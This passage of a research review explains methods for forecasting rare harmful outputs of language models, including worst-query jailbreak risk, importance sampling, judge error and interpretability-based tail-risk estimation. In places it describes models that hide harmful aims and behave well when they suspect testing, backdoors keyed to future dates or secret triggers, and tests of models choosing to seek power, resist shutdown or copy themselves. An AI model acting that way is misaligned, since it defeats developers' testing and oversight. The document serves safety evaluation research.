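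The same line gives the behaviour frequency, which is the share of queries above a probability threshold. The line reaches 10% at about one query in 6.6 million, so that is the forecast share for a 10% threshold.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main test, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that does not refuse requests generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 topics involving dangerous chemical or biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base versions. They compared their forecasts with those of a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and so relies on typical queries to predict extreme ones.

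| Average error, in powers of ten | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The Gumbel-tail forecast of worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and its average error was 1.7 powers of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by more than three powers of ten on average.

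Underestimating risk is more dangerous than overestimating it, because it makes a model look safer than it is. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Jones and colleagues take 50% as the mark of an unbiased method. But even a perfect estimate of *Q*ₚ(*n*) would fall below the actual maximum about 63% of the time, because that is the chance that a batch of *n* queries contains at least one above *Q*ₚ(*n*). Measured against 63%, the Gumbel-tail method leaned further towards caution than they thought, and the baseline was less biased.

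The tests of worst-query risk and aggregate risk used the probability of one fixed sentence. The test of behaviour frequency used the probability of a key word in that sentence, given the words before it, because most whole-sentence probabilities were too small to cross the thresholds. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and counted those that contained the key word anywhere. Forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.17 powers of ten, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the highest probability in the test would also be the highest in deployment. When the maximum was below 50% in the test and above 50% in deployment, the forecast was above 50% three times out of four.

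The researchers also tested the method on ordinary instructions instead of attacks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere, under 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. The forecasts of the highest probability of choosing the bad option were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. The method's advantage was smaller when the probability had stayed below 50% throughout the test, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. In those cases, its forecasts were off by 14 points, compared with 18 for the baseline.

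The most important limit is that the evaluation and deployment queries came from the same distribution. Replaying recent traffic can bring a test closer to that condition, but attackers change their queries in response to the model, and users find new uses for it. Jones and colleagues did not test such shifts. They also point out that with only ten scores, chance differences between test sets can move the line a long way. A test set may also, they note, be too small to reach the part of the tail where the line is straight. Their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as the test, and a forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion would extend the line twice as far as that.

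### A test on real prompts

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the same method to real users' chatbot prompts that are marked as toxic in the public WildChat collection. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one of the worse cases, a forecast made from 250 prompts for 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60.

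They separate errors due to chance from errors due to the shape of the tail. Even when the tail is straight, the method tends to forecast slightly too high because of how it estimates the rarity of the top scores in a small sample. The forecast is also too high if the true tail flattens, but too low if the tail bends upwards, so that scores rise faster than the line as queries get rarer. It is also too low when a rare kind of input is missing from the test.

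Whether a forecast is too high or too low can depend on the size of the test. Using a larger set of flagged prompts, Schwarzer and Niekum made forecasts for ten times as many prompts as they had scored. For one small model, the forecasts were too low on average when they scored 1,000 prompts and too high when they scored 25,000. A developer therefore can't correct the method by adding a fixed safety margin.

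Their own remedy was to train the model itself to lower the forecast's error, while limiting other changes to the model. On toxic WildChat prompts, this cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of new prompts. They acknowledge that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure, since a model might lower it without becoming safer.

### Importance sampling

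These forecasts require an elicitation probability for each query, and estimating that probability for realistic harms means sampling many answers. An estimate to within 10% requires about 100 harmful answers, so if the probability is 1 in 10,000, it takes about a million sampled answers.

Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, an old technique for estimating rare events. They draw answers from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers much more often, then correct for the alteration. If the original model would write an answer *y* with probability *P*(*y*) and the altered one with probability *R*(*y*), the estimate from *k* answers is

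*p̂* = (1/*k*) Σ *h*(*y*ᵢ) *P*(*y*ᵢ)/*R*(*y*ᵢ)

where *h* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. The ratio gives less weight to answers that the alteration made more likely. On average the estimate equals the original model's true probability, provided that the altered model can produce every harmful answer the original can.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered model gives it half the time. Each harmful answer from the altered model then gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. About 250 of 500 answers from the altered model will be harmful, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001, the correct probability. Five hundred answers from the original model would contain no harmful ones 95% of the time.

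The technique goes wrong when the alteration favours only some of the harmful answers. Suppose the original model has two kinds of harmful answer, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000, and the altered model gives the first kind half the time but the second only once in a million. Nearly every run of 500 answers will miss the second kind and give an estimate of half the true risk. About one run in 2,000 will include it, with a weight of 50, and give an estimate of about 10%. These rare high estimates make the average over all runs correct.

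Angell and colleagues therefore choose the altered model to keep the weights as even as possible. On 313 harmful requests, and on smaller sets of questions that encouraged models to flatter the user or make things up, their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. The method requires access to the model's parameters, so outside testers could not use it on most commercial models. The researchers tested it only on single exchanges with models that do not reason before answering.

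### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Before using importance sampling, Angell and colleagues directly sampled 10,000 answers to each of the 313 requests. The requests did not use tricks to get around a model's safety training. The first column of figures below comes from a single answer at temperature 0, and the second from 10,000 answers at temperature 1.

| Requests with at least one harmful answer | One answer | 10,000 answers |
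|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Testing Llama-3.1-8B with one answer per request would suggest that almost all the risk lay in about five requests, but with 10,000 answers per request, about 230 produced something harmful. These counts don't show how evenly the risk is spread, because a request counts the same whether it produced one harmful answer or thousands. Llama-3.1-8B also looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B with few answers per request, but after about 1,000 it had given harmful answers to more requests.

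### Small changes of wording

To see how much phrasing matters, Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. The new versions generally meant the same as the original and were not designed as attacks, but they often changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

For one request about spreading prejudice, the most dangerous rewording raised Phi-4's estimated probability from about one in a million to 19%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 0.02% to 45%. The lowest estimates in the study are as small as 5 in a trillion, which no amount of direct sampling could check, so the exact size of the largest shifts is uncertain. But direct sampling confirmed that the dangerous rewordings were dangerous. On 100 of the requests, the researchers drew 100 new answers to the original and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimate:

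| Requests with a harmful answer in 100 tries | Original wording | Most dangerous rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

This sensitivity makes it harder to describe where a model fails. People usually describe a slice by its meaning, such as "requests for help with fraud". Suppose that one of 25 wordings of a request has a 19% chance of a harmful answer and the others have practically none. The average for the request is 0.76%. That may be well above the headline rate, in which case the request's meaning does identify a region of error. But nearly all the risk comes from one wording, and a tester who tries one wording at random will miss it 96% of the time.

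It is not known whether the dangerous wordings share a recognisable feature. If they don't, the high-risk region inside the topic is not a slice. That region may also differ between models. The same rewording of the request about prejudice was the most dangerous for Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-7B, but a different one was the most dangerous for Llama-3.1-8B. An operator can still apply extra checks to the whole topic, although this means checking many harmless answers. A filter built from a list of known dangerous wordings would be much less reliable.

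A forecast can cope with this sensitivity if the test includes enough different wordings. Angell and colleagues put 30% of the 7,725 rewordings in a test set and used them to predict the worst-query risk among the rest. If a share *F*(τ) of test queries has an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds τ is

1 − *F*(τ)ⁿ

The predictions were close to the actual results. But the split was random, so practically every request had some of its rewordings in the test set, and the experiment did not involve new subjects. The formula also doesn't extrapolate. If no test query exceeds τ, it gives a risk of zero however large *n* is, so forecasts for much larger deployments need something like the Gumbel line.

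### Probabilities of one in a billion

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to estimate much smaller probabilities. They tested 319 events in two small models, GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma 2 with about 2.6 billion parameters. Most of the events were a particular token appearing in a text of 10 to 50 tokens. The rarest had a probability of about one in a billion. Measuring that to within 10% by ordinary sampling would take about 100 billion texts.

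For GPT-2 events rarer than one in 10 million, 95% of estimates from 128 texts were within a factor of about 15 of the true probability. Preparing the altered model took far more computation than drawing those texts. Even counting this preparation, the method needed on average over 800 times less computation than ordinary sampling for events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million.

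The efficiency gains were much smaller for events that required three tokens, at most 35-fold when the tokens' order was fixed and 11-fold when it was not. Ordinary sampling was more efficient for the more common of these events.

Yang and colleagues chose token events because they could calculate the right answers independently, using the model's probabilities for every possible next token. Nobody has comparable reference values for a realistic failure, such as an agent deleting a database. An estimate of one in a billion for such a failure might be correct, but there is currently no good way to check it.

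### When the judge is wrong

Someone or something has to decide which outputs are harmful, and with thousands of answers per query it is nearly always another language model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the formula for the effect of the judge's mistakes. Applied to harm, if θ is the true rate of harmful outputs, the judge will flag a share

θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

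where sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs it flags and specificity is the share of harmless ones it passes. Suppose one output in 100,000 is harmful, and the judge catches 90% of harmful outputs but also flags one harmless output in 1,000. The measured rate is then about one in 1,000, which is 100 times too high. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) makes the same point more generally: its analysis shows that raw judge scores are too high when the true rate is low and too low when it is high.

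Solving the formula for θ removes the bias if the judge's error rates are known, but for rare harms they are seldom known precisely enough. One false alarm in 1,000 harmless outputs is compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from about 0.003% to 0.56%, and most of that range is far above a true harm rate of one in 100,000 (0.001%).

A judge's error rates measured on one model's answers may not hold for another model's. In one of Fiedler's tests, a judge marking answers to biology questions did little better than chance on one model and considerably better on another. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates can make the worse model look like the better one.

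Some of the harmful answers that Angell and colleagues counted could be false alarms. With 10,000 answers per request, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would find at least one "harmful" answer for 63% of requests, even if the model never gave any. Olmo-3-7B had at least one answer flagged for only 17.9% of requests, which suggests that the judge was more accurate than that. But if false alarms fell evenly across requests, a rate of 2 in 100,000 would be enough to produce the entire 17.9%. The same rate would account for less than a quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's 74%, although Llama's harmless answers may be easier to mistake for harmful ones.

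Judges also disagree with one another. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight automated evaluators on the same 1,040 responses to an attack on two Llama models. The attack's success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the evaluator and the model. Based on human labels, it was 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. The evaluators disagreed on 112 responses, or 11% of the total, so a person could settle every dispute by reading just those. They included 39 of the 48 successes that people identified.

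A judge can get the overall rate nearly right while flagging the wrong outputs. In the same comparison, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 58 responses, close to the true 48, but only 13 of the 58 were real successes. Anyone who used its verdicts to find the model's weak spots would have mostly examined responses that weren't successes.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked safety judges against 6,442 human-labelled examples and found that false alarms considerably inflated the reported success of attacks. Attacks can make a model produce garbled text unlike the judge's training data, so an attack may appear to work better only because the judge misclassifies that text.

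The Gumbel-tail method is especially vulnerable to mistakes of this kind because it uses only the ten highest scores. If a judge repeatedly mistakes harmless answers to certain queries for harmful ones, those queries are likely to be among the ten, and the fitted line will then reflect the judge's errors instead of the model's. Jones and colleagues avoided this problem in their main tests by calculating the probability of a fixed sentence or key word, which needs no judge. A developer who uses a judge can have a person read a sample of the flagged answers to those ten queries before extending the line.

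## Failures whose triggers no test sample contains

A forecast based on the riskiest queries in a test works only if the test includes some queries of the kind that will cause failures. Suppose a model behaves well until its input shows that the date is 1 January 2028 or later, and then fails half the time. If one test query in 10 million mentions such a date, a test of 100,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing none. The scores of the other queries contain no sign of the failure, so a line fitted to them can't predict it. From 2028 on, nearly every query could carry the trigger, and the failure rate would rise from 1 in 20 million to about 50%.

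### Sampling a known slice on purpose

If a tester thinks of dates, this failure is easy to find. The tester can write 100 queries with later dates, and the model will fail on about 50 of them. Stratified sampling, a standard technique in surveys, turns such results into an overall error rate. The tester divides the inputs into slices, tests each one separately, and averages the results, weighting each by the slice's share of real use:

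standard error = √(*w*₁²*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)/*n*₁ + *w*₂²*e*₂(1 − *e*₂)/*n*₂ + …)

Suppose a slice holds 1 in 100,000 queries and the model fails on half of the queries in it. Testing a hundred queries from the slice is enough to estimate that it contributes about 5 failures per million queries overall, with a standard error of 0.5 per million. A random sample of all queries would need about 20 million queries to give the same precision.

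The tester can reuse the measured rates when the mix of inputs changes. If the slice grows to 30% of queries, it will account for 15 percentage points of the overall error rate. This assumes that the tester's queries resemble the real ones. A model that is also affected by other clues to the date, such as recent news, might respond differently to 100 artificial queries that only state the date.

Stratified sampling can't help with a slice nobody has thought of, because that slice stays in the "everything else" group, where a test is as unlikely to include it as it would be without stratification.

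### The case for looking inside the model

Developers might still be able to estimate the probability of such a failure from the model's internal workings, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024). The essay considers an AI system that suggests engineering plans and must never suggest one that causes large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. Its argument has four premises:

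1. In adversarial training, a red team searches for inputs that cause a catastrophe, and developers train the model until those inputs no longer do. This can leave failures that the team did not find.
2. Real use will include inputs that the search missed. Users try new things, attackers may put in more effort than the red team did, and a model with harmful aims might behave well whenever it suspects a test.
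3. The red team's way of generating inputs still has some probability of producing a trigger, even if that probability is too small for the team ever to see one.
4. Structure inside the model can indicate how large that probability is.

If all four hold, developers could estimate the risk without a single failing input, and could then train the model to lower the estimate.

The claim that a search has some chance of success needs the most defence. A model that hides harmful aims has to judge whether it is being tested, and it will probably be wrong occasionally. If it is wrong once in a trillion tries, no red team will notice, but the probability of a catastrophe under testing will be above zero. The Alignment Research Center expects that probability to be far lower for a harmless model, because catastrophic plans are too complex to arise by accident. A rough estimate of the probability could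 therefore distinguish the two models.

This reasoning fails if the model waits for something the red team cannot produce, as the essay acknowledges. The trigger might be the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that the model expects someone to solve later. (A planted backdoor that responds only to a secret key raises the same difficulty.)

To show how structure could reveal a risk, the essay uses the example of a detector that flags a plan only if it is extreme in 20 respects at once. In the example, a separate internal feature of the model produces each extreme, and each feature is active 1% of the time. If the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are active is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small for any search to measure. But if the same inputs activate all 20, the probability is 1%. The probability therefore depends almost entirely on how the features are related,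 which is the hardest part to find out.

### Modelling one layer at a time

One way to make such an estimate is to follow the whole distribution of inputs through the network. A program approximates the activations in one layer with a many-dimensional bell curve, calculates how the next layer changes that curve, and approximates the result with another bell curve. It repeats this up to the final layer, where the curve gives the estimated probability of a catastrophe.

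The Alignment Research Center considers this approach fundamentally flawed, because a summary of each layer doesn't record how the network computed its values. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next layer computes the same function and checks that the two answers match. They always match, but the program treats them as two unrelated coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of a match.

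A method that allows only for activations that some real input could produce has another flaw, which matters especially for rare triggers. Suppose a network has either one trigger among *N* possible inputs or none, with equal probability, and nobody can feasibly tell which. A sensible estimate of its failure rate is 1/(2*N*), but the method's estimate must be zero until it finds the trigger. A useful method must therefore give weight to possibilities that may turn out to be impossible.

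If computer scientists are right about which problems are hard, no efficient method can be accurate for every network. The hope is for estimates good enough to catch a model that would deliberately cause a catastrophe. The essay gives the example of logical formulas made of *C* clauses, where a random assignment of true and false satisfies each clause with probability 7/8. Treating the clauses as independent gives (7/8)ᶜ as the chance of satisfying the whole formula. That is the right average for random formulas, but it may be badly wrong for a formula someone chose because it is often true. Training selects a network in a similar way, so the essay proposes starting from an estimate that treats the network as random, then updating it with whatever information training used.

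### Searching for rare outputs or extrapolating to them

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the same organisation compared both approaches on a much simpler problem. They fed eight kinds of random token strings, such as hexadecimal digits, Spanish words and Python code, to language models with one, two and four layers. For each kind, they picked up to 256 target tokens and asked how often the model would rank each target first as the next token.

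The researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to measure the targets' probabilities, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times. A random sample of that size would contain, on average, less than one case of even the most common target.

Two of the methods search for inputs that produce the target output. Like the estimates of harmful answers to a given query, they use importance sampling, but they change the distribution of inputs instead of answers. They then reweight each input to correct for the change. Stratified sampling makes the same correction for a whole slice at a time.

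The simpler search favours tokens that tend to raise the target's logit, the score that determines its rank, and treats each position in the input separately. The other takes a random walk, changing one token at a time, and visits inputs in proportion to

*P*(*x*) e^(*M*(*x*)/*T*)

where *P*(*x*) is the normal probability of input *x*, *M* is the target's logit and *T* controls how strongly the walk favours high scores. It can find combinations that the simpler search would miss, such as a target that comes first only when the last two tokens are the same.

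The other two methods use activation extrapolation, which doesn't require finding an input that produces the target. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, then calculates how often the gap would close.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) records the model's final activations on *n* inputs and splits each into a part along a direction that favours the target and an uncorrelated remainder. It then combines every first part with every remainder, which gives *n*² artificial activations, or about 4.3 billion from 65,000 runs, and counts how many would put the target first. If the two parts are independent and matter equally, a one-in-100-million event should appear after roughly 10,000 runs, but if only one part matters, QLD is no better than ordinary sampling.

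The researchers scored an estimate *p̂* of a true probability *p* by

loss = *p*/*p̂* − ln(*p*/*p̂*) − 1

which is 0 for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low.

| Average loss | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single guess for all targets | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
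| Search, each position separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Search by random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Searching worked better than extrapolating at every size. On the largest model, the random walk cut the loss by 44% compared with a single guess, while QLD cut it by 18%. Even so, a loss of 1.48 is equivalent to always estimating about 11 times too high. QLD's advantage over a single guess also shrank as the models grew. QLD still did worse than the searches when given many more runs, which shows that its two parts were not really independent.

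Wu and Hilton are still interested in extrapolation because search can't feasibly find some triggers. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Finding an input that gives a chosen output is infeasible, but treating the output as random gives a good estimate of how likely that output is. Extrapolation could also offer a new way to train models, whereas training a model to lower a search-based estimate amounts to adversarial training.

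### Reaching a rare event in steps

The searches often found no input that produced the target, so they estimated its probability as zero, which made their loss infinite. Wu and Hilton solved this by rescaling each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. A developer could not do that, because the true probabilities are what they are trying to estimate.

Parulekar and Liu, in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score that accepts zeros:

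loss = *p*^(α−2) ∫ (*t* − *p*)(*t* + ε)^(−α) d*t*, with *t* running from *p* to *p̂*

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when *p̂* is zero. The factor in front keeps the penalty for a tenfold error about the same whether the true probability is one in 100,000 or one in a billion. The user chooses α according to which mistakes are worse. When α is 1.5, overestimating and underestimating by the same factor add about the same loss. When α is 2, underestimating adds more, and with ε at zero the score equals the one in the table.

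They also adapted adaptive multilevel splitting to work on a model's final activations. The method scores each activation by how far the target's logit falls short of the highest one. It starts with many artificial activations drawn from a distribution fitted to real ones. It discards those with the worst scores, copies the rest, and moves the copies around at random without letting their scores get worse than the current cutoff. It repeats this until the target has the highest logit, then multiplies together the fractions that passed each cutoff to get the estimate. If a tenth of the activations pass each of eight cutoffs, the estimate is 10⁻⁸, even though each step only has to measure a one-in-ten event.

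With α at 1.5, splitting beat every other method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. Without the rescaling, the searches no longer came first. With α at 2, QLD did better than splitting because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest targets. For a severe failure, overestimating is safer than underestimating. But QLD showed this tendency in only three small models, and it could underestimate in others.

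The comparison is least certain for the rarest targets. A target with a probability of one in a billion appeared only about four times in the 4.3 billion runs, so its "true" probability has a standard error of 48%. Splitting can also count activations that no actual text would produce.

### Estimates without any sampling

Researchers can now estimate rare events accurately in one kind of network without running it on any inputs. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. They gave the networks random weights and assumed that inputs follow a bell curve. Their program passes a summary of the activations from layer to layer, as in the approach described above, but can also keep cumulants, numbers that describe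 how far the distribution departs from a bell curve.

They tested how well the program could estimate how often an output would exceed a high threshold in networks with four hidden layers of 256 units. With about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary runs, the program's typical error was under 30%, even for probabilities of about one in 570,000. A sample of 5,695 runs would contain no such event about 99% of the time.

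The best versions estimated average outputs with a squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's on networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller on networks with four. On networks with eight hidden layers, the version that kept the most cumulants did worse than sampling.

These methods have good guarantees only for random networks, and training makes a network's weights far from random. Perhaps for this reason, a small network that Wu and colleagues trained using their estimates learned slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. They think a method for trained networks would have to separate the structure created by training from the remaining randomness, and would probably need a record of the training. They conjecture that with such a record, methods of this kind could match any sampling method. One could then estimate how often one chess program beats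 another without having them play.

### From a single token to an agent's actions

None of these experiments tests anything close to a catastrophic action by a large AI agent. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* points out that a filter could easily block a single dangerous token. The failures that matter involve long stretches of text or many actions in the outside world. The language models had at most four layers, and their inputs were random strings, not conversations. Researchers have applied importance sampling over outputs to whole harmful answers from larger models, but this method starts from a query that someone has already chosen.

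The methods also need a measure of how close the model came to failing. The logit provides one for a single token, but there is no obvious equivalent for an agent that deletes a database after an hour of ordinary work. If a trigger works like a password, a guess that is almost right may get the same score as one that is completely wrong, and a random walk or a splitting method would then have no signal to guide its search.

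### Defining a catastrophe

These methods need a definition of catastrophe that a computer can apply to any output, and a common objection is that nobody can write down exactly what counts as one. One reply is to use another model's answer as the definition. For example, code could count as buggy if GPT-4 ends its answer with "YES" when asked whether the code contains bugs.

The Alignment Research Center suggests detecting catastrophes with a weaker model that developers trust. This checker would get more time than the stronger model, could question it and run experiments, and would flag anything the checker did not understand. The stronger model might still produce a harmful plan that the checker has no chance of recognising, and the estimated risk of that plan would be zero. And if the checker's false alarms are more common than deliberate catastrophes, developers can't use the estimate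 to tell a dangerous model from a safe one. According to the essay, nobody yet knows how to build a good enough checker.

### Choosing the inputs

Any estimate applies to a particular distribution of inputs, and nobody knows what inputs a model will receive in future. Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution wide enough to give every possible input some probability. The extreme case is to pick every token at random. If the trigger is one exact sequence of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 48,262, as in their models, a random sequence of that length matches it with a probability of about 2 in 10⁹⁴. The method would have to distinguish that probability from zero.

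Most of those inputs would also be gibberish. Accidental failures on gibberish would far outnumber deliberate ones unless a catastrophe were defined so strictly that no model could produce one by accident. With such a definition, a positive estimate would be evidence that a trigger exists, but it would not show how often users will encounter it.

A more realistic choice is to have an AI system write possible attacks and to use the distribution of everything it might write. This gives plausible triggers a much higher probability, but it can still miss a trigger that depends on information that only the model under test has.

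### Understanding the network

Estimates from a model's internals may require a better understanding of neural networks than anyone has. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to fully understand how networks work, but has shifted over the past year towards research it expects to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Smith and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that Google DeepMind's team had also moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks. These decisions partly reflect the growing urgency of other safety work, so they don't prove that full understanding is out of reach. But they make it less likely that either team will soon reach the understanding these estimates may require.

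Knowing what each neuron in a model responds to does not give the probability that 20 rare features will be active together. This is true even if most neurons can be understood, as Cammarata proposes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. His working hypothesis is that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

A stronger reply is that an estimate may not require human understanding. The program for random networks works directly from the weights, without anyone interpreting individual units. Whether a similar method can work on a trained language model is an open question.

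Lindsey describes tools that inspect a model's activations to catch bad behaviour as it happens. If such a tool detected the behaviour, it could respond even when nobody had predicted the trigger, but only after the trigger had appeared.
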